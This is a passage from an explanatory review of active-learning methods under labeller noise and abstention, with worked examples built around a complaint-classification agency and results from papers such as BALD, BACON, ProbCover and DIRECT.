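and P(2) is the same with the two rewards swapped. The remaining probability, which works out as (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(1) × P(2), goes to "About Equal". When δ is 0, nobody ever gives that answer and the formula reduces to the standard model. With δ = 1, the value in most of their simulations, people say "About Equal" 46% of the time if the rewards are the same and 10% of the time if they differ by 3.

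In the simulations, the extra "About Equal" answer consistently reduced the number of wrong choices and made learning faster. It even helped volume removal, because a pair of identical options is no longer the optimal query once the three answers have unequal probabilities. To find out why it helped, Bıyık and colleagues ran a version that discarded the "About Equal" answers. This version learned more slowly in three of the four tasks, so the answer provides useful information as well as preventing forced guesses. The user studies did not offer this option, so the evidence for it comes only from simulated users who follow the formula.

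### When the assumed labeller is wrong

Information gain depends on a model of how people answer, and Bıyık and colleagues say the main limit of their approach is the accuracy of that model. The simplest mistake is to assume the wrong error rate, which can affect both how the software interprets answers and which queries it selects.

If the software assumes that labellers are wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 25%, two matching answers about a contested complaint will make it more than 99.9% certain of the label, although the real chance that both are wrong is 10%. The information gain it calculates for similar complaints then drops to almost nothing, so it stops asking about them and keeps any mistake. Overestimating the error rate wastes money. If the software assumes a 45% error rate when the truth is 5%, it needs one label to lead by 15 answers to reach the 95% confidence that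 a single answer would have justified.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations of reward learning. Their choice model multiplies rewards by a coefficient β, which represents a person's reliability. When two options differ in reward by 1, a person with β = 0.1 chooses the better one 52% of the time, and a person with β = 1 does so 73% of the time. Assuming too high a β did much more damage than assuming one too low. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise anyone without a good estimate of β to err on the low side.

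If each plausible model is certain what the right label is, and labellers err equally often on every query, raising the assumed error rate lowers all the information gains but keeps their order. The software therefore selects the same next query even if the assumed rate is wrong. The order can change when labellers err more often on some queries than on others. Suppose half the models put a complaint at 0.8 and half at 0.2, and labellers always read it correctly. Its gain is 0.28 bits. The contested complaint in the table has a gain of 0.71 bits if labeller errors are ignored, but only 0.15 bits if labellers get it wrong a quarter of the time. Software that ignores those errors would pick the contested complaint, even though the other is more informative.

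Ghosal and colleagues separately tested how β affects the choice of queries and the interpretation of answers, in simulations where the software could ask for a comparison, a full demonstration of the task or a signal to stop the robot. When people were much more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations, using the right β to choose queries made a large difference, because the software undervalued comparisons when it used the default. When the default was too high for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, the β used to interpret the answers had a significant effect.

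They estimated β by first asking people to answer according to a reward function already given to the software. In their simulations, 20 calibration answers for each kind of feedback were enough to perform nearly as well as with the true β. A study with seven people supported this result. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which they had deliberately made awkward to give, and it helped most when the software chose which kind of feedback to ask for. The agency could do something similar with complaints whose class it already knows.

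Fitting one number is not enough if the choice model has the wrong form. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a fitted β partly made up for short-sighted decisions but did not help when people were systematically too optimistic about outcomes. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, for which the model's form is especially uncertain. In a study it cites, people who saw the same comparisons on several days departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time on some of them, and their answers varied more on hard comparisons.

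Keswani and colleagues simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, and compared BALD with random queries. When noise affected only the final choice, so that mistakes were common for close calls and rare otherwise, BALD outperformed random queries even at high noise levels. It lost most of that advantage when the simulated people's underlying weights varied from one question to the next, unless the variation was small. This is probably because larger differences between the patients also magnify the effect of the shifting weights, so choosing options further apart no longer makes the question easier, and BALD cannot find queries that people answer reliably.

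BALD also did no better than random queries when the simulated people relied heavily on features hidden from the software. With ten features to weigh, it did the same as random queries or worse if people's preferences changed completely after 20 or 30 comparisons. BALD had chosen its questions to suit preferences that no longer applied, whereas random queries do not depend on earlier answers.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that a wrong model is especially dangerous in active learning because the learner uses it both to select the data and to fit them. Expected information gain offers no protection against a wrong model because it contains no term for how well the selected items represent those the model will later be applied to.

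One response is to make the choice model more detailed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature in each query its own reliability coefficient, which is zero if the person is not paying attention to that feature. But the software sets these coefficients before it asks the question, so the method replaces an assumption about errors with one about attention.

### Learning the error rate from the answers

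Another response is to estimate the error rate along with the other unknowns. Researchers who study perception have done this for some time, since their subjects sometimes stop paying attention. Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, model an observer who lapses with a fixed probability λ on each trial and then responds without regard to the stimulus. On all other trials, the response depends on the stimulus and is less predictable when the stimulus is hard to judge.

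The model therefore separates lapses from errors caused by hard stimuli, which a single answer can't do. Even an attentive observer is expected to make mistakes on hard stimuli, so mistakes on easy ones are evidence of lapses. Bak and Pillow's software updates its estimates of λ and of the observer's response pattern after every trial, then selects the next stimulus by information gain. In simulated experiments, some based on recordings of macaques judging the direction of motion, it needed substantially fewer trials than random selection.

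When the labeller's error rate is also unknown, a query can score highly because its answer would reveal more about the labeller than about the task. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of BALD that counts only information about the parameters of interest. Bıyık and colleagues faced the same choice when they treated the "About Equal" threshold δ as unknown. Excluding information about δ took much more computing, so they tested a faster version that gives it the same weight as information about the task. Their simulated people had thresholds from 0 to 2. The software did best when it knew each person's threshold in advance, but even when it had to learn the threshold, it did better than software that never offered the "About Equal" answer.

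Patron, Leiber and Puolamäki (2026), in *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise*, learn the error rate while sorting items into groups. Their software, BACON, has a labeller judge whether two items belong together. It never repeats a pair, on the grounds that one person's repeated answers are unlikely to be independent. Mistakes can still be detected because the answers have to be consistent. If a labeller groups complaint 1 with complaint 2, and 2 with 3, but says that 1 and 3 belong in different groups, at least one of the three answers is wrong.

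After each answer, BACON draws many possible groupings that fit the answers and the similarities between items reasonably well. For each grouping, it counts the answers that the grouping contradicts and updates its estimate of the labeller's error rate. The estimate starts at about 15%, roughly as if BACON had already seen one error in six answers. If a grouping contradicts 19 of 100 answers, the new estimate is (1 + 19)/(6 + 100), or about 19%. In a run on images of handwritten digits, with a simulated labeller who made 19 errors, the estimate stayed near its starting point for the first 30 queries and then moved towards the true rate.

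Patron and colleagues also tested software that used a fixed error rate instead of learning it. The true rate was 10%. A version set to 1% did better at first, for fewer than ten queries, and then fell behind because it gave too much weight to wrong answers. A version set to 30% started slowly and needed more queries to reach the same quality. In this test, the version that learned the rate did almost exactly as well as one given the true rate.

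Patron and colleagues show that even when a labeller's error rate ε is known, one yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 − H(ε) bits, which is 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate and 0.28 bits at 20%. Gaining 100 bits therefore takes at least 100 answers from a perfect labeller, 189 at a 10% error rate or 360 at 20%, however well the software chooses its queries.

Across 16 datasets, BACON had the best average rank of the methods tested at simulated error rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. Much of this advantage came from how it interprets answers. A version that chose its pairs at random often beat the competing methods, and performed about as well as the full version on datasets with two or three groups. Selecting pairs by information gain made a clear difference only on datasets with five or more groups.

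BACON assumes that labellers are equally likely to err on every pair, so the expected entropy is the same for all pairs and information gain reduces to uncertainty sampling. BACON can learn that a labeller is wrong 20% of the time, but it cannot represent that most of those errors come from ambiguous pairs, so it will keep querying those pairs.

Patron and colleagues acknowledge that people probably make more mistakes on ambiguous pairs, and give the formula for a pair with its own error rate. If the software gives two items a probability ρ of belonging together, and labellers err on that pair at rate ε, the gain is H(ε + (1 − 2ε)ρ) − H(ε). The gain is zero if the software is already certain or if the labeller is guessing, so the formula would rule out both trivial and ambiguous queries. BACON does not estimate these separate rates, which would take far more data than estimating a single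 overall rate. If two labellers disagreed on 20% of the agency's 200 pilot complaints, there would be 40 disagreements, or about seven for each of the six classes, which is too few to show which kinds of complaint cause them.

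## Keeping selection away from noisy and unlearnable items

Selecting queries by information gain avoids ambiguous items only if the software can estimate how much of the uncertainty more data would remove. This is hard with neural networks, because a single confidence score mixes uncertainty about the model with uncertainty about the answer. The usual remedy is to measure how much predictions differ across several networks, or across the versions of one network that Monte Carlo dropout produces. But a large network can memorise random labels, and each version is likely to memorise them a little differently. Their predictions then differ on noisy items as well as unfamiliar ones, and the software counts all of these differences as model uncertainty.

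### Noise-seeking in neural networks

Zhu and Nowak proved that a learner can waste its budget on items that split labellers evenly. Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022) showed the same failure in neural networks in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions* ("heteroskedastic" means that some regions of the data are noisier than others). In a small demonstration, they drew four crescents of points, one for each class, and gave the points in one crescent random labels. Least confidence sampling took almost all its queries from that crescent, and the resulting classifier was right 54% of the time, compared with 85% for a method designed to avoid noise.

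The next experiments used larger pools built from two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN, with randomly labelled images added until they made up 80% of each pool. In the hardest version, the added images all came from one class and many were repeats. Each run started with 2,000 labels and added 1,000 in each of ten rounds.

| Selection method | Clean images among those selected, CIFAR-10 | Final accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean images among those selected, SVHN | Final accuracy, SVHN |
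|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
| Least confidence | 11% | 27% | 10% | 30% |
| Margin | 11% | 30% | 8% | 38% |
| BALD | 12% | 32% | 13% | 43% |
| Core-Set (diversity) | 94% | 40% | 100% | 66% |

BALD chose clean images less often than random sampling did, although it should have avoided the noise. When the noisy images were all identical black squares, however, 81% of its CIFAR-10 selections were clean. With squares in 100 different colours, the figure fell to 19%, about the same as for random sampling.

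Few real pools are 80% noise. When Khosla and colleagues reduced the noise to 20% on CIFAR-10, in a version with some extra training on unlabelled images, least confidence scored 55%, random sampling 57% and margin sampling 58%. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) tested three tabular datasets with up to 30% of labels wrong. On average, margin sampling never did worse than random sampling, whether the errors were spread evenly or concentrated on difficult items, though its advantage with clean labels was only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Noise-seeking therefore seems to need a large noisy region that the model cannot learn to ignore, and ordinary labelling errors may not be enough to cause it.

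### Items that people can answer but a model cannot learn

A query can be useless even when its label is correct. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. Overall, the methods did no better than random sampling, and they sometimes did worse.

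Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions in one large dataset, that confidence started low and stayed low. These questions came in groups, which they call collective outliers. Some required reading a word on a wall, which is easy for a person but which those models could not do. Others, such as "What is on the shelf?", had several correct answers. The selection methods picked many of these questions early and moved on to easier ones only when these were running out.

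Removing the half of the pool with the lowest learnability scores made active learning two to three times as efficient as random sampling. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped less still. This supports the outlier diagnosis, although half the pool includes much more than the outliers. The score multiplied the model's average confidence on a question by how much that confidence varied, so the filter probably also removed very easy questions, on which confidence is high but steady.

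Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on text. Their model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pool held 60,000 pairs from three collections, and each run started with 500 random pairs, then chose 3,500 more. No method consistently beat random sampling. After they removed the least learnable 25% of the pool, the uncertainty-based methods recovered modestly. On a fourth collection, outside the pool, entropy sampling with dropout reached 77.8%, compared with 74.2% for random sampling. On the three collections in the pool, the better of the two uncertainty methods led by less than one point.

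Hard items were not always harmful. Snijders and colleagues trained models on 4,000 pairs of chosen difficulty. On the easiest collection, training only on the two hardest of four levels gave 34% accuracy, about chance level for three classes, while training on the two easiest gave 86%. On the most difficult collection, however, medium and hard pairs gave 39%, compared with 37% for easy and medium pairs. Many of the hardest pairs in that collection had correct labels and needed skills such as reasoning about dates. In the other two collections, the hardest pairs were more often mislabelled or had no clear answer.

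The two studies also differ in the order in which uncertainty methods selected items. In the text experiments, they selected easy pairs first and harder ones later, whereas in the picture experiments they selected the impossible questions first. The size of the starting sets may explain this. The text model began with 500 labels, and its predictions were still uncertain for nearly every pair, while the picture models often began with 10% of the pool, which was 40,000 questions in one dataset.

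### Spreading queries across the pool

The simplest protection is to spread queries out. Core-Set selection represents each item by its activations in the network's last hidden layer, so that similar items lie close together. It finds the unlabelled item farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, queries it, and repeats. This prevents it from choosing more than one copy of the same noisy image, because once one copy is labelled, the others are at distance zero from it.

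Khosla and colleagues acknowledge that diversity methods did so well in their tests partly because there were few distinct noisy images. Ambiguous complaints all differ in wording, so these methods would probably protect the agency less. Core-Set also failed on the picture questions because it kept choosing outliers. The models had no useful representation of these outliers, so they kept looking different from anything already labelled. Core-Set was also slower, taking 5.5 hours for ten rounds, compared with 3.5 for least confidence or random sampling.

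Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning*, combined diversity with uncertainty. Their method shortlists the items with the smallest margins, groups them into clusters away from items already labelled, and takes one from each cluster. On an artificial problem where half the clusters had random labels, its accuracy averaged 48% over the run, compared with 39% for random sampling and 27% for least confidence. It improved on an earlier method of the same kind on only one of six real datasets.

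Another approach uses changes in a network's predictions during training. Khosla and colleagues observed that a network soon settles on a poor compromise for items with conflicting labels, but keeps changing its predictions for items that are difficult but clean. Their method, LHD, compares the network with a running average of its earlier versions and queries items on which the two differ. By itself, LHD did about as well as Core-Set. It gained a clear advantage when the network also trained on its own most confident predictions for unlabelled images. This step raised accuracy on the hardest CIFAR-10 pool from 40% to 64% for LHD, and from 27% to 50% for least confidence sampling. It also increased LHD's computing time from about 5 hours to 16, but required no more human labels.

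### Filtering out unsuitable items

Removing bad items from the pool would be more direct if the agency knew which ones they were. Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt estimated how much that knowledge would help. They trained a classifier on all the available labels and scored each item by how much more confident this classifier was than the current one. An item scores low if even the fully trained classifier is uncertain about it. This method had the highest average accuracy of any they tried on four of the six real datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, it averaged 50.8%, compared with 46.2% for ordinary least confidence and 48.5% for random sampling.

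On their artificial problem, however, the same filter cut the proportion of noisy items from 39% to 10% but still did far worse than random sampling, because its queries came from too few parts of the pool. A filter therefore needs to be combined with some way of keeping the queries diverse.

All three filtering experiments used labels that a real campaign would not have. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest recalculating learnability after each round from the labels collected so far, or training a separate classifier to recognise items outside the task, but they tested neither. The agency could try training such a classifier on its 200 pilot complaints, by having labellers mark those that belong to no class or have half the text missing. A filter may also remove difficult items that the finished classifier will have to handle, like the date problems in the text experiments.

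### Scoring queries by the predictions they improve

A gentler alternative to filtering is to give low scores to items that would provide little information about the inputs the model will have to classify. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG), from *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, scores an item by how much an answer is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty about the label of another input, averaged over those inputs, rather than its uncertainty about its parameters.

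Suppose the plausible classifiers split evenly over how to file complaints about a discontinued loyalty scheme and, independently, over how to file complaints about subscription renewals. If the labeller's answer is reliable, a query about either complaint has a BALD score of 1 bit. If a quarter of future complaints are about renewals and none are about the loyalty scheme, the EPIG score is 0.25 bits for the renewal complaint and zero for the loyalty scheme complaint.

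EPIG needs an unlabelled sample of future inputs, and comparing every candidate with many of them takes more computing. It also relies on the same estimates of model uncertainty that caused problems for BALD. It might not have helped with the picture questions either, because the outliers were a large part of the task itself and an average over future questions would include them. EPIG is more promising where the pool mixes relevant and irrelevant sources. For the same reason, Snijders and colleagues recommend research on selection that takes account of the target data.

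### When one wrong label stands for a neighbourhood

Spreading queries out makes each label more important. ProbCover, a method for small budgets, draws a circle of fixed radius around every item in a feature space, which usually comes from a network trained earlier without labels. It queries the item whose circle contains the most uncovered items, marks them all as covered, and repeats. A covered neighbourhood gets no more queries, so if its one label is wrong, no nearby label contradicts it. If each of the agency's 1,000 queries covered 50 complaints without overlap, and 10% of the answers were wrong, 5,000 complaints would be covered only by a wrong label.

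In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) check labels before counting a neighbourhood as covered. After each small batch, a filter flags labels that seem wrong. The simplest filter trains several classifiers on different parts of the labelled data and rejects a label if fewer than half of them agree with it. The neighbourhood of a rejected label stays uncovered, and the next query there goes to a different item, on the assumption that the same labeller would probably repeat the mistake.

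With simulated labelling errors, this generally improved ProbCover's results on two image datasets. The advantage remained when a perfect filter removed every wrong label before training for both methods, so at least part of it came from better selection.

Human errors are harder to handle because they cluster. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which 40% of the human labels are wrong, Shafir and colleagues used each image's 20 nearest neighbours to predict whether its label was right, and the predictions were correct about 65% of the time. They compare this with the 50% they would expect if errors were evenly spread, but guessing "right" every time would have scored 60%, so the clustering looks fairly weak. It can still be a problem when a method returns to a neighbourhood until it gets a clean label, because the method could use much of its labelling budget in a bad neighbourhood. Shafir and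 colleagues therefore added a version that reduces the weight of items near a rejected label. If the filter rejects 40% of all labels, those items count for 0.6 each instead of 1. On the human labels, this version generally did best, by a small margin.

The filter is the main weakness. On clothing photographs with about 38% wrong labels, its estimate of the noise level was wrong, so Shafir and colleagues had to supply the figure themselves. Training on all the labels then worked better than discarding the suspicious ones. In their experiments, each batch had as many items as there were classes, so the agency would have to stop and run the filter after every six answers. Larger batches would be easier on labellers, but the filter would catch mistakes later.

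Coverage also suits only the start of a campaign. Earlier research that they cite found that coverage works best with a few labels per class, while uncertainty sampling works best with hundreds. The agency's budget allows about 167 labels per class, so the agency could reasonably start with coverage and switch to uncertainty or information gain later.

### Rare classes with noisy labels

Selecting for coverage favours crowded parts of the pool, so rare classes need another approach. If only 1% of complaints concern fraud, a classifier trained mostly on other complaints may assign fraud probabilities near 50% to complaints that have nothing to do with fraud. Uncertainty sampling then selects those complaints and finds few fraud cases.

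*Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* (Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DIRECT, which turns each class into a threshold problem like the one for urgent complaints. For fraud, DIRECT ranks the pool by how far the classifier's score for fraud exceeds its highest score for any other class, then looks for the position that best separates fraud from everything else. It samples at random from an interval that might contain this position, keeps the part where a threshold would contradict the fewest answers, and repeats. Unlike in plain bisection, one wrong answer cannot rule out the correct half. DIRECT uses half of each round's budget for this search and the other half for the items closest to the thresholds, which should include both fraud and other complaints.

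Nuggehalli and colleagues tested DIRECT on image collections with rare classes. On one collection with 20% of its labels wrong, existing methods did worse than random sampling, while DIRECT needed over 60% fewer labels than random sampling. With clean labels, an older method did slightly better than DIRECT on the same collection. The errors were simulated and equally likely on every image. People make more mistakes near a threshold, where DIRECT requests most of its labels, so the agency should expect a smaller reduction in labels.

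DIRECT also needs large batches. With 50 queries per round and six classes, the search for each threshold would get about four answers. In one test with many classes, DIRECT did better on rare classes but lost a modest amount of accuracy on common ones, which may not suit an agency that mostly handles billing complaints.

### Warning signs during a campaign

Nearly all these experiments used stored or simulated labels, so they give no tested thresholds for when to intervene. They do suggest what to monitor, and each measure needs a random sample for comparison.

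The first is agreement between labellers. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) also notes that people make more errors where classifiers are uncertain, so agreement will usually be somewhat lower on selected items than on random ones. A large or growing gap suggests that selection has shifted towards ambiguous items. If labellers disagreed on 20% of the agency's 200 random pilot complaints and on 40% of 50 selected complaints given second opinions, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Fifty second opinions would be too few to detect a rise to 25%, and they would use 5% of the budget.

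Rising abstention takes no extra work to monitor, but it has more than one cause. Labellers who are tired or badly paid will skip more complaints of every kind. The agency can separate the causes by including a few randomly chosen complaints in every batch. If abstentions rise on the selected complaints but stay level on the random ones, the selection method is probably the cause.

Neither measure would have caught the questions about words on walls, because people agree on those and answer them readily. Such questions can be detected when queries keep coming from one region and the classifier's predictions there don't improve. The agency could divide the pool into about 50 clusters of similar complaints at the start and compare each cluster's share of the queries with its share of the pool. A cluster with 2% of the complaints and 30% of the queries may just be hard to learn, and worth the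 money. If the classifier still can't predict the next labels from that cluster after several rounds, the agency should limit its share of the queries and have someone read a few of the complaints to find out why.

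## Making use of abstentions and refusals

An abstention can cost the agency as much as a label, because somebody still has to read the complaint. The software can discard the abstention, give lower scores to complaints that are likely to draw another abstention, or use it as evidence about where the boundary between two classes lies.

### Discarding abstentions

The simplest option is to delete the empty answer. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, where crowd workers entered 0 when they were unsure. But an abstention leaves the classifier and its scores unchanged, so the next query goes to the same complaint or a similar one.

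Suppose that 2,000 of the agency's 50,000 complaints are scanned letters with an illegible second page. Labellers answer 2% of queries about these letters and 95% of queries about everything else. The classifier is most uncertain about the letters, so the first batch of 50 queries is all letters and returns about one label. One label hardly changes the scores, so the second batch is all letters too. After 20 batches the agency has paid for 1,000 queries and has about 20 labels, while random sampling would have produced about 913 labels. Removing each letter from the pool after an abstention would not help, because there are more letters than queries.

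Robinson, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests*, compare regions with very low response rates to black holes that absorb the whole budget. They simulated labellers who answered 30% of queries on average across four artificial datasets. In one version, every item had the same response probability, while in another, nearly all the non-responses came from one region, where the response probability was 0.001. Each run made 500 queries, in 50 rounds of ten. If all of them went to that region, the chance of getting no labels would be 61%.

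When abstentions were spread evenly, learning slowed but the classifiers kept improving. When abstentions were concentrated in one region, the classifiers stopped improving or even got worse as the queries accumulated. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to the loss of labels, which every abstention causes, and to the gap that concentrated abstentions leave in the training data. The classifier stays uncertain about the gap while becoming more certain about other items, so a growing share of the queries goes to the gap. The damage lessened as they raised the response probability in that region, and it largely disappeared once the probability matched that of the other regions.

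### Discounting items that labellers are likely to skip

An obvious correction is to multiply each item's acquisition score by its response probability. If labellers answer queries about a contested complaint 20% of the time, its information gain of 0.71 bits becomes an expected gain of 0.14 bits per query. A complaint with a gain of 0.28 bits and a 90% response probability has an expected gain of 0.25 bits, so it ranks higher after the correction.

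The response probabilities come from a second model, which predicts whether a labeller will answer. This model is trained on every past query, including those that drew no label. Its estimates will still be poor for kinds of complaint that labellers have rarely seen, and an estimate that is too low could permanently exclude those complaints.

Robinson and colleagues guard against this by using an optimistic estimate, the 95th percentile of the plausible response probabilities. Suppose labellers have answered 40 of 200 queries about scanned letters and one of five about transcribed phone calls. Both response rates are 20%, but if every rate was equally plausible at the start, the 95th percentile is about 25% for the letters and 58% for the calls. The higher estimate makes the agency more likely to query calls, so it learns more about them. If labellers skip the next 15 calls, the estimate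 for calls falls to 21%, below that for letters.

The discount postpones queries about silent regions but does not rule them out. A letter with a gain of 1 bit and a 2% response probability scores 0.02 bits, so the software will query such letters again once no other complaint scores higher.

In the simulations, the correction clearly improved query by committee on three of the four datasets. It helped uncertainty sampling less, but uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling on these datasets. On the fourth dataset, where the items formed a U shape, the correction made the results worse. Labellers had mostly answered items from one side of the U, and the best boundary for that side was wrong for the other. As Robinson and colleagues hid more of the side with few answers, the fitted boundary rotated until it had the two classes the wrong way round. Weighting the answered items more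 heavily can correct milder imbalances, but it cannot make up for a region with no labels.

Robinson and colleagues also tested the correction on records from the shopping site Taobao. Showing a product to a user counted as a query, a click counted as a response, and the label was whether the user then bought the product. Over 25 rounds of 5,000 queries, the correction improved the model's ability to rank purchases above non-purchases by up to 10%. Putting unanswered items back in the pool made very little difference. The size of the gain depended on the response model, which they built by taking the true clicks and reversing some of them at random. A response model trained only on past behaviour would probably produce a smaller gain.

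### Learning the abstention pattern during the campaign

An agency with no record of past queries has to learn which complaints labellers skip at the same time as it trains the classifier. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* presents a method for this, called BALAF. It starts with many candidate abstention patterns, each of which gives every complaint a probability r that the labeller will abstain. If the labeller abstains, the method multiplies each pattern's weight by its r for that complaint. If the labeller answers, the method multiplies the weight by 1 − r and also updates the classifier. BALAF assumes that a labeller who skips a complaint once will always skip it, so it never queries that complaint again.

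BALAF does not simply multiply a score by the response probability. One version selects the complaint with the highest value of

1 − r² − (1 − r)² Σ p²

where r is now the average over the weighted patterns, and the sum covers the predicted probability p of each class. If "urgent" and "not urgent" are equally likely, a complaint that labellers always answer scores 0.5. The score rises to 0.67 when r is one third, falls back to 0.5 at two thirds and reaches zero when an abstention is certain. BALAF therefore prefers a complaint that labellers skip a third of the time to an equally uncertain one that they always answer.

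This happens because the formula is the same as for volume removal, with "no answer" as another possible answer, so queries that would mainly reveal the labeller's habits also score highly. The paper proves that always choosing the highest-scoring query achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of the method's objective. However, that objective counts knowledge of the abstention pattern as well as of the labels, so the proof does not guarantee an accurate classifier.

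In the paper's text classification experiments, simulated labellers always refused a fixed share of the items, and each method had 300 queries. The table shows the shares of refused items at which BALAF beat both random sampling and ordinary active learning.

| Items the labeller refuses | Pattern learned during the campaign | Good estimate available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | Above 40% | Above 30% |
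| Easy, far from the boundary | Above 50% | Most shares tested |
| Hard, near the boundary | 20% to 40% | Generally better |

The agency is most likely to face labellers who refuse hard items, and this is also the case where learning the pattern from scratch helped over the narrowest range. Outside that range, no active method did much better than random sampling unless it started with a good estimate of the pattern. The estimate in the last column was generous, because it came from a model trained on the labeller's actual refusals across the whole training set. The result still suggests that the agency should keep its abstention records, which could provide the starting estimate when the same people label again. On the Taobao data, where most queries went unanswered, Robinson and colleagues found that BALAF performed almost the same as active learning with no correction.

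### Finding a boundary from silence

So far, the software has used abstentions only to learn about the labeller. It can also use them to learn about the task if people abstain more often near the decision boundary. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* uses this pattern to find a threshold like the one that separates urgent complaints from the rest.

The algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the threshold, at first the whole ranking from 0 to 1. It sends queries to the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along, and repeats all three until one of these differences is statistically significant:

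- Labellers answer more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint. The threshold must be closer to the midpoint, so the algorithm drops the lowest quarter of the interval.
- Labellers answer more often at the three-quarter point than at the midpoint. The algorithm drops the highest quarter.
- Most labels at the quarter point are "not urgent". The threshold lies above that point, so the lowest quarter goes.
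- Most labels at the three-quarter point are "urgent". The threshold lies below it, so the highest quarter goes.

The algorithm then starts again on the remaining three quarters of the interval. Suppose the threshold is at 0.3 and the response probability is the square root of the distance from it. Labellers answer 22% of queries at 0.25, 45% at 0.5 and 67% at 0.75. Answers are more common at 0.75 than at 0.5, so the algorithm can drop everything above 0.75 without using any labels. Locating the threshold to within 1/1000 takes about 22 such steps.

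The number of queries needed to estimate the threshold depends on which of three conditions the labeller meets, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the labeller never becomes less likely to abstain as queries approach the threshold from either side, and that the labels it returns are right at least half the time. Under this condition, if the algorithm finishes, its estimate is within the target error with high probability, but there is no limit on how many queries it might need.

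A further condition limits how often the labeller can abstain or err. In its simplest form, a labeller queried at distance x from the threshold answers with probability at least xᵃ, and its answers are wrong with probability at most (1 − xᵇ)/2. The bound on errors is the Tsybakov noise condition with exponent b in place of κ − 1. The abstention exponent a describes how quickly answers become rarer near the threshold. For a target error of ε, the number of queries is then of order ε^−(a+2b), ignoring logarithmic factors.

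For example, when a = b = 1, a labeller shown a complaint at distance 0.1 answers one query in ten, and 55% of those answers are correct. Detecting that small a majority takes on the order of 100 labels, and each label takes about ten queries, so the labeller must be queried on the order of 1,000 times.

The strictest condition is that the response probability falls by at least some fixed proportion each time a query's distance from the threshold shrinks by a third. The algorithm can then rely on abstentions alone, so the accuracy of the labels no longer matters, and the number of queries drops to order ε^−a. The next table shows how many times more queries it takes to make the target error ten times smaller.

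| Abstention exponent a | Noise exponent b | Using abstentions | Relying on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The algorithm does not need to know a or b in advance, because it stops at whichever test succeeds first. The paper also compares a labeller who never abstains but gives random labels close to the threshold with one who abstains at the same rate and is otherwise always right. If that rate is 1 − x, making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many queries when the labeller guesses, but ten times as many when the labeller abstains. The agency should prefer an "I don't know" to a guess, because a random label can point the wrong way.

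When the abstention rate is flat, abstentions don't help locate the threshold, so discarding them loses no information. In the paper's example, labellers abstain 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Queries at 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35 all get the same response rate, which would be equally likely if the threshold were at any of those points. The algorithm has to rely on the labels, and each one takes about three queries to obtain.

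These rates also leave out large constants. By the usual standards of a statistical test, distinguishing a 10% response rate from a 20% one takes about 200 queries at each point, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. The agency would use up its 1,000 queries well before it located the threshold precisely. The paper has proofs but no experiments with people. Its algorithm also needs new, independent responses at the same position, so the agency would have to query neighbouring complaints or different labellers. I would use the result to understand what a learner can infer from abstentions, not as a procedure to copy.

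### Adding the response to the value of a label

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, extend the idea to ordinary classifiers with many features. They assume that the response probability depends partly on how uncertain the correct classifier would be about an item. A query then provides information equal to

r J + r(1 − r) q qᵀ

where r is the response probability. J is the information in a returned label, which measures how strongly the label's probabilities depend on the model's parameters. The first term is therefore the discounted score again, the value of a label multiplied by the chance of getting one.

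The second term is the information in whether the labeller responds at all. The vector q measures how sensitive the log-odds of a response are to each parameter, and the product q qᵀ is a matrix that can be added to J. The factor r(1 − r) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. It is 0.25 when r is 50%, 0.09 when r is 90%, and zero when r is 0% or 100%, because a fully predictable outcome provides no information.

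If abstentions depend on the classifier's uncertainty, q shrinks to zero exactly at the boundary. Uncertainty peaks there, so a small shift of the boundary in either direction hardly changes the uncertainty, and an abstention doesn't indicate which way to move the boundary. Far from the boundary, uncertainty is close to zero and also hardly changes. Responses are most informative at intermediate distances, which is why the threshold algorithm compares response rates at separate points.

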